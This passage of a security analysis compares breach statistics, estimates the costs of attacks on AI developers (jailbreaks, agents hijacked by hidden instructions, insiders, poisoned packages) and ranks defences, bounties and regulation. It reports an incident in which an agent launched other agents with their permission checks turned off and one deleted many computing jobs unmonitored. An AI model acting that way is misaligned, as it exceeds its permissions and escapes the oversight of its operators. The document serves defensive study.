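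Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations in 2025. It counts only cases where investigators could identify how the attacker first got in. Google owns Mandiant, so Google's summary of these figures is not an independent check. Microsoft (2026) uses data from its customers and covers July 2025 to June 2026.

| How the break-in began | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Microsoft, incident response |
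|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% | 24% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% | – |
| Phishing by email or voice | – | 17% | 38% | 23% |
| Suppliers | – | 5% | 17% | – |
| Insiders | – | 6% | 14% | – |

*2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) gives Verizon's figures for flaws and credentials, and SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's for cloud cases. Microsoft's figure for flaws covers attacks on internet-facing applications. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that that figure was 15% a year earlier, while phishing was 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly publish accounts of particular incidents and campaigns, which don't provide comparable percentages.

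Software flaws come first in three of the four columns, which is the most obvious challenge to the ranking. One reason is that the cases in the ranking barely include the cheapest kind, a known flaw that the victim hasn't fixed. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days. Some of these flaws must be very cheap to exploit, which fits RAND's judgement that even amateurs have a fair chance of exploiting them.

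For a careless deployer, unpatched software therefore also belongs in the two lowest cost bands. Frontier developers probably repair known flaws faster, which would force attackers to find new ones. The most common attacks aren't always cheap, though. The flaws that attackers used most often in Mandiant's cases were zero-days in business software, and one expensive zero-day can give them access to many companies at once.

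Mandiant's cloud figures match the ranking much more closely. Phishing, suppliers, stolen credentials and insiders account for 85% of those cases, and software flaws for 6%. Frontier developers and their suppliers keep a great deal in the cloud, so this is probably the better comparison for them. But two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were largely responsible for the high share of voice phishing, and the order of attack paths in these figures could change if they changed their methods.

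### One attack, several categories

The share of breaches that involve suppliers depends heavily on how breaches are counted. Suppliers account for 5% of Mandiant's cases, but Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches. Mandiant puts each case in one category, based on how the attacker first got in. Verizon's 48% includes breaches that also appear in other categories, such as those that exploited a flaw in a supplier's software.

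The Mercor breach would be hard to classify. If the thieves logged in to Mercor's VPN with credentials that the poisoned LiteLLM package had stolen, an investigator who saw only the login would record stolen credentials, while one who traced them back to LiteLLM might record a supply-chain attack. Mandiant says its category for stolen credentials typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is a login with a valid password, so it may well include attacks that began at a supplier.

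Verizon's 13% also understates the role of stolen credentials, because it covers only the first step in a breach. Attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password management software. Part of the fall to 13% occurred because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to get information or access.

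Even Microsoft's own figures for phishing differ. Phishing started 23% of the break-ins that its incident response team handled, but only 11% of those seen by Defender Experts, its monitoring service. In the monitoring data, another 30% began when a user ran something malicious, 20% with a valid account and 13% when a user pasted in a harmful command. An attacker could use a phishing message to bring about any of these. If deception includes every case that needed a user's help (phishing, running something malicious and pasting in a command), it accounts for 54%.

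Microsoft (2026) also reports that, among attacks on AI systems in its Azure cloud, malicious links inserted into a model's input or output made up 52% of the activity, jailbreaks 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of credentials 10%. The large number of attacks through the input fits the view that they are cheap. But these figures are shares of activity, not of successful attacks, so a thousand failed jailbreaks could add more to the total than one login with a stolen key.

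Insiders are less common across all of Mandiant's cases than you would expect from their low price. Most of the insiders it found were North Korean technology workers, though it also saw criminals bribe employees and contractors for their passwords. Bribery may be rarer than phishing because the person offered a bribe might report it.

Attacks run by AI agents hardly appear in the breach statistics. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and Microsoft said the volume of attacks run by AI remained low up to June 2026. Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026. The reports can't yet show whether criminals have adopted Hacktron's methods on a large scale, and the low share of AI attacks in 2025 is poor evidence of what such attacks cost in late 2026.

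### What the public record leaves out

A break-in becomes a public case only if it succeeds, someone notices it and someone announces it. For any path:

Public cases = attempts × chance of success × chance of detection and disclosure

Suppose, in an invented example, attackers try 1,000 bribes and 1,000 poisoned packages, and 10% of each succeed. If 5% of the successful bribes and 80% of the successful packages become public, the public record will contain five bribes and 80 poisoned packages. Poisoned packages will look 16 times as common, even though both paths worked equally often.

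An insider can plausibly go undetected for longer than a poisoned package. The package reaches thousands of machines, where many security companies can find it, while an insider uses normal permissions and may go unnoticed for months, as Ding did. Mandiant says long-running espionage and North Korean workers helped raise the median time victims took to discover an intruder from 11 days to 14.

The public record also probably understates thefts of know-how compared with thefts of customer data, because companies may have to notify customers when they lose personal data but have less reason to announce the loss of a training method. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) acknowledges that secrecy around breaches leaves some details missing even from its own data.

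Technical attacks look cheaper than they are when estimates leave out failed attempts, as with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours. Bribery estimates have the same problem, because an employee who ignores an offer seldom tells anyone. FAR.AI's jailbreak prices are much better because they include the cost of every failed attempt.

Legal protection lowers researchers' costs further, so Hacktron's $3,000 is closer to the price of a demonstration than of a crime.

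Finally, most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Hacktron and Cathedral sell security work, Microsoft sells login and monitoring tools, and developers like to publish tests that their models pass. This affects which attacks get attention and how serious they sound. For example, jailbreaks get more attention than contractor bribery partly because developers can run public contests for jailbreaks but not for bribery.

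### Which positions hold up

The ranking of the cheapest paths is fairly certain for attackers who already have access. A contractor with a working login pays almost nothing to misuse it, and undetected cases would make this path more common than it appears, not more expensive. Exposed keys are similarly cheap to exploit, because anyone who finds a working key can use it immediately. The number of people who have such access or find such a key is much less certain.

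Jailbreaking the weakest model also keeps its place in the ranking. If FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5 were ten times too low and its lower limit for Claude Fable 5 ten times too high, jailbreaking Grok would still cost less than half as much ($580 against $1,400). But these prices are for models that developers offered in July 2026, and one new classifier could change either price.

Phishing is probably one of the cheapest ways to get customer data. The messages were cheap in every trial, and Mandiant and Microsoft both report that attackers commonly get in through deception. But Mixpanel is only one case, and nobody has said how many messages its attacker sent. Bribery could be cheaper than phishing at a supplier that requires security keys but pays its support staff badly.

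The ranking of AI agents is much less stable. A criminal team that hires experts would pay $21,000 per project, more than a $15,000 bribe even if every project succeeded. If a better model raised the success rate from one in five to one in two, experts working for themselves would see their cash cost per success fall from $15,000 to $6,000, within the range of the published bribes. A better model could also cut the hired experts' time from 90 hours to 30, reducing the cost of their project to $9,000.

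Other evidence suggests that intruders often need fewer software flaws after they get in. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers used no software flaw in 83% of the incidents where they gained extra permissions. An agent that finds one way in may then be able to rely on passwords and careless settings, as OpenAI's models apparently did at Hugging Face.

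Hidden instructions are the least certain of the nearly free attack paths, because few criminal cases are known and success rates vary widely between models. The same email could be the cheapest way to attack one company but fail against another.

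## Which defences to buy first

Many cheap attacks depend on stolen or misused access, so the first defences to buy are those that make such access less useful. Keys that expire, hardware security keys and a short delay before installing package updates are cheap enough for almost any deployer. Two-person approval and caps on outgoing data mainly help companies that hold valuable model weights.

Nobody has tested these measures against one another, so the order in this table is a judgement. A measure ranks higher if it costs little and blocks an attack that is cheap to carry out.

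| Measure | Case it would have stopped or limited | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that expire, with spending limits | METR, Cline, LiteLLM in October | A thief who acts within minutes |
| Hardware security keys | Probably Mixpanel | Stolen login sessions, harmful files |
| Stricter help-desk checks | None of the AI cases | Attackers who never call the help desk |
| Delayed and pinned package updates | LiteLLM (both times), Cline's users | Malicious code that nobody notices during the delay |
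| Narrow agent permissions | Cline | Data the agent needs for its job |
| Narrow supplier access | Mythos, Mixpanel | Staff who misuse data they need for their work |
| Fewer connections between business software | Hacktron's and Cathedral's break-ins | Flaws in software the company can't do without |
| Two-person approval | No public case | Know-how, and two people who work together |
| Caps on outgoing data | Mercor | Small secrets |

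### Logins and the help desk

The evidence is clearest for security keys, because attackers had working passwords for Cloudflare accounts and still couldn't log in. At an assumed price of $50 per key, giving 500 employees two keys each costs $50,000. Setting them up also takes time. Keys would probably have prevented the Mixpanel theft too, but the company hasn't explained exactly how its attacker got in.

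If a company buys security keys but leaves its help desk unchanged, an attacker can sometimes easily get around the keys by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost one. The American company Clorox alleges in a 2025 lawsuit that its outsourced help desk gave passwords to a caller without checking who was asking, and that the resulting attack cost it $380 million. No publicly known break-in at an AI developer began this way. Stricter checks make it harder for employees who really are locked out to get back in, and nobody has measured well how much the checks help.

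### Keys that expire

The keys used in the Trivy, Cline and second LiteLLM attacks still worked between eight days and about five months after someone should have cancelled them. If they had expired after a day, nobody would have had to remember to cancel them.

A key that expired after 24 hours would also have helped METR. At the thief's average rate of spending, it would have limited the loss to about $29,000 instead of $600,000, unless the thief could also collect the replacement key while the machine was still open to the internet. A spending limit is a useful second defence, especially against fast thieves. The fastest in Google's report could have spent $3 million in a day.

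Using keys that expire mainly takes engineering time, and a product can stop working if its software fails to renew one. Some companies now sell tools for this. SecurityWeek reports that the password company 1Password has introduced a way to give OpenAI's Codex credentials only when it needs them.

AI developers can also look for signs that someone is using a customer's stolen key. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary, Anthropic caught several attacks on customers only by examining many requests over time. It plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose. But some customers choose a service because it keeps no data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system in September that combines zero data retention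 with automated monitoring for misuse.

### A day's delay for new packages

The poisoned LiteLLM releases and the unauthorised version of Cline were each available for eight hours or less. A company that waited one day before installing any new release would have avoided all of them. Some evidence also supports pinning dependencies to specific versions, which protected customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version in March.

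Delaying ordinary updates does almost no harm, but delaying security fixes is dangerous, and companies already install those too slowly. Someone therefore has to decide which updates can't wait. A delay also helps only if somebody discovers the malicious code before the delay ends. Without the bug that exposed the March attack on LiteLLM, waiting a day might not have protected a company at all.

Scanning packages before anyone installs them reduces this dependence on other people running into malicious packages first. Anthropic (2026) lists scanning among the security plans it published in October 2024, along with keeping an inventory of all the software it uses.

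### What suppliers can reach

Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in April to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the path stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. This may be the same incident as the Discord group's access, since the dates match, but Bloomberg's source described a contractor's login and a guessed address.

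In either version, restricting the account to the models its job required would have kept the intruders away from Mythos, even if nobody had noticed them. Anthropic's quick response could not replace that restriction, because the contractors had already had access for two weeks.

According to the same report, about 50,000 people vetted only by Anthropic's suppliers used its models for feedback work between May 2025 and April 2026. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing their access (the invented figure from the Glasswing example), the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99%. Better vetting can't solve a problem of that size, so the developer has to limit what each account can do.

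The equivalent for data is to send less of it, as OpenAI could have done with Mixpanel. Restricting a testing firm is harder, because evaluators need broad access to find problems, and someone has to adjust their permissions for each project. Narrow access also doesn't stop a support worker from photographing records they have to open for their job.

### Business software and agents

Hacktron got from a public forum to OpenAI's internal code because access to one account gave it access to another. rootxharsh and colleagues write that the employees' accounts might also have given access to many other connected services. OpenAI could have limited the damage by keeping the forum's login separate from staff's work accounts, or by asking for a security key again before an assistant opened internal code. Either step would have been somewhat less convenient for employees.

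Anthropic can do less of this with the sales and personnel software that Cathedral exploited. A company can stop such programs from sharing data unnecessarily, but a payroll system has to store salaries. When Anthropic turned off the affected software after the break-in, its staff presumably had to work without it until the supplier confirmed a fix.

Agents need similar limits because a developer can't guarantee that they will ignore hidden instructions. In a July draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) writes that nobody knows how to completely secure an agent that reads material from outsiders. Cline's agent only needed to read and sort bug reports, so it had no reason to run where it could expose the keys for publishing software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside testers to keep API keys out of the environments where agents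 run and to block internet access by default.

Permissions can fail even without an attacker. In one incident described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, old instructions led an agent at Anthropic to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Nobody was monitoring them, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

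Anthropic offers an economic reason to think that hijacking agents is hard. If it were easy, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to run models for free, and there is no known operation of that kind. The absence of such operations is weak evidence, because criminals can already use models for free by stealing API keys.

### Controls around the weights

With two-person approval, nobody can open the weight store alone. If 2% of employees would help a thief, as in Nevo's example, and the two people act independently, the chance that both would help is 0.04%. In practice they may not be independent. A colleague who approves requests all day may stop reading them, and an attacker who has taken over one employee's account can send a plausible request from it.

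The rule also has to cover changes to itself. Otherwise, an attacker with enough control can remove it, as the LiteLLM attacker could have done in October. Approval slows engineers down, and it wouldn't have stopped Ding, who was allowed to read the documents he copied.

Caps on outgoing data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Anthropic introduced preliminary caps in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard with more than 100 security controls. It said it hoped to make the limits so low that even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. To set the caps, the company also had to learn where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

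Thieves stole about four terabytes from Mercor in about eight days. Capping outgoing data at one megabyte a second would have stretched that to 46 days. But a data supplier routinely sends large files to its customers and might not be able to operate with such a low cap. There is no public case of a cap stopping the theft of frontier weights.

### What Anthropic does and whom it excludes

Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most developers have. OpenAI covered some of the same measures in its 2024 description of its research network, and Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels for its models.

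Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls. Besides the two just described, they include hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Another rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, which would make some stolen credentials useless anywhere else. The August report lists the same ten but with caveats on six blacked out, so outsiders can't tell which have known gaps.

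These controls aim to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, its standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A change that month extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

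The exclusion has not narrowed since then, although Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy in February 2026. That month's risk report defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't mention skill, so an ordinary engineer who could be bribed or blackmailed may fall outside the standard just because their job involves the weights. Ding would have counted as a sophisticated insider if he had been able to request such access, however disorganised he was.

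Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks in August. It said that no frontier developer could defend against them.

Anthropic has changed its security practices more than its promises. In April 2026, it began a company-wide security effort, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. At an assumed $400,000 a year per engineer, two months of their time would cost $10 million, not counting the cost of delayed products. The company also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

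Anthropic acknowledges that this work did not cover its model evaluations, particularly those run by other companies. The published list of improvements also doesn't include purchased business software, the kind of software Cathedral used to get in.

Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. In August, it was checking only 0.2% of some of its internal AI traffic. Anthropic's February policy describes such targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The same weakness applies to security, because the company can change a goal it is about to miss, though it does publish the changes and its reasons.

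### Cheap measures or protection against states

One of those changes shows that the two priorities need the same staff. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a project on extreme security by 15 May 2026. It was designing a small prototype of its work on isolated networks, with strict physical security. On 5 May, it postponed the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on what it calls "leveling up across the board".

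In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it expected a greater safety benefit from the general improvements. It argues that security depends on the weakest link, and so on getting many small things right. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. The public cases support this choice, since no known attacker needed to defeat the strongest controls around the weights.

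Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, makes the opposite case in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024. He expects the strongest states to make leading AI companies a high priority, so those companies will need SL5. Citing RAND, he says the research needed for SL5 might take five years. A company that waits until a state is clearly trying to steal its weights will therefore be too late.

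Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind its competitors, so he doubts any company will do it without government help, though commercial incentives might be enough for SL3 or even SL4. This is a strong reason not to leave protection against states to each company's own ranking of costs and benefits.

In his example, China stole designs for the F-35 fighter despite the US government's strong interest in protecting them, which shows how determined a state can be. But its hackers first attacked less secure contractors and then used that access to reach other companies. Even a state may start with the easiest targets, so securing them makes attacks harder for states too.

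Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had narrowed the gap between state-sponsored and individual attackers, so the distinction is also becoming less useful. Another reason to invest early is that, according to its August risk report, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close the other ways to use or copy a model.

A five-year programme to reach SL5 that began when Ladish spoke would end in early 2029. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, expert research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is right, no one can finish SL5 in time, and only the measures that take weeks will be ready. The slowest parts of SL5 still need to start now, because a data centre is hard to redesign once it is built, but the rest of the money should go to the cheap measures first.

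Anthropic seems to have moved towards this position. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, but had put little effort into the physical controls. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. It has added goals for the security of its data centres and aims to complete most of its general improvements by July 2027.

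### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to stop, including outside groups and insiders. The code lists measures such as two-step logins, email filtering, prompt software updates and background checks, and allows alternatives that achieve the same goal.

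Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders fits awkwardly with the code's requirement to defend against insiders, but the code doesn't specify how capable an insider a company must be able to stop. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

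California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, and then follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer whose framework promises little is at low risk of a fine. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York also requires a published framework.

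SB 53 requires companies to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A spy who quietly copied a model wouldn't trigger that duty. A June proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would count the theft itself as a critical incident, which would give the public a better chance of learning about such thefts.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) covers stronger options. It examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four approaches for AI.

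| Approach | How it works | Level of security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new agency inspects developers, tests their defences and can suspend their operations | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government must pass an outside audit | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules and can withdraw its certificate | Medium to low | Low |
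| Self-regulation | The government shares intelligence and expertise | Low | Low |

Only the first option would cover every high-risk developer and set standards designed to stop attacks by states. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI is. If policymakers expect catastrophic harm, strict government rules may be justified. SB 53 is closest to self-regulation, with a legal duty for developers to be open about how they regulate themselves.

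The EU code and SB 53 apply to model developers, so they don't directly set security requirements for Mercor, Mixpanel or OpenCode, which don't train frontier models. Yet attackers found some of the cheapest ways in through these three. A rule that made developers responsible for their suppliers' logins and keys would probably prevent more break-ins in the next year than a rule about isolated networks.

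### Is $6,500 enough?

Hacktron's researchers kept at least $3,500 of OpenAI's $6,500 bounty after paying for AI use, based on the figures in Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026). If they worked the 90 hours assumed in the earlier estimate, they earned at least about $39 an hour.

The amount was generous compared with OpenAI's first bounties. In April 2023, shortly after the programme began, Fortune (2023) found that the average payment was $1,287.50 and most were between $200 and $300. One person had received $6,500. But OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and reaching the company's internal code seems close to the kind of finding a top reward is for.

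OpenAI had a reason to pay less, since only one of the two faults was its own. The researchers also gained publicity that should bring their business new customers. And a bounty doesn't have to match what a spy agency would pay, because most researchers wouldn't sell to one.

It does have to make honest work worthwhile. A researcher who needs to earn a living from bounties can break even only if:

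Bounty = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

With the earlier figures of $21,000 per project and one success in five, the bounty would have to be $105,000, close to OpenAI's maximum. If better models cut the cost to $9,000 and raised the success rate to one in two, $18,000 would be enough. On either estimate, $6,500 is too little. It pays only for the fault that OpenAI had to fix and leaves out what an attacker could have reached by combining that fault with another.

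OpenAI started a separate bounty programme in March 2026 for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reports rewards of up to $7,500 for flaws in OpenAI's agent products. That also looks low for an agent that might expose a customer's email or source code.

Developers could save money on bounties for jailbreaks. Anthropic compared an automated system with the people who had tried to get past its biological weapons classifiers for a bounty. On eight questions and three versions of the classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged its own test, but if the result holds up, the company could spend more of its bounty money on break-ins that cross several companies' software,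 as Hacktron's did.

A larger reward wouldn't be enough while the rules exclude software such as the forum, because a researcher who followed the rules would have stopped before finding the way to the code. OpenAI could ask the companies that host its services for permission to include those services.
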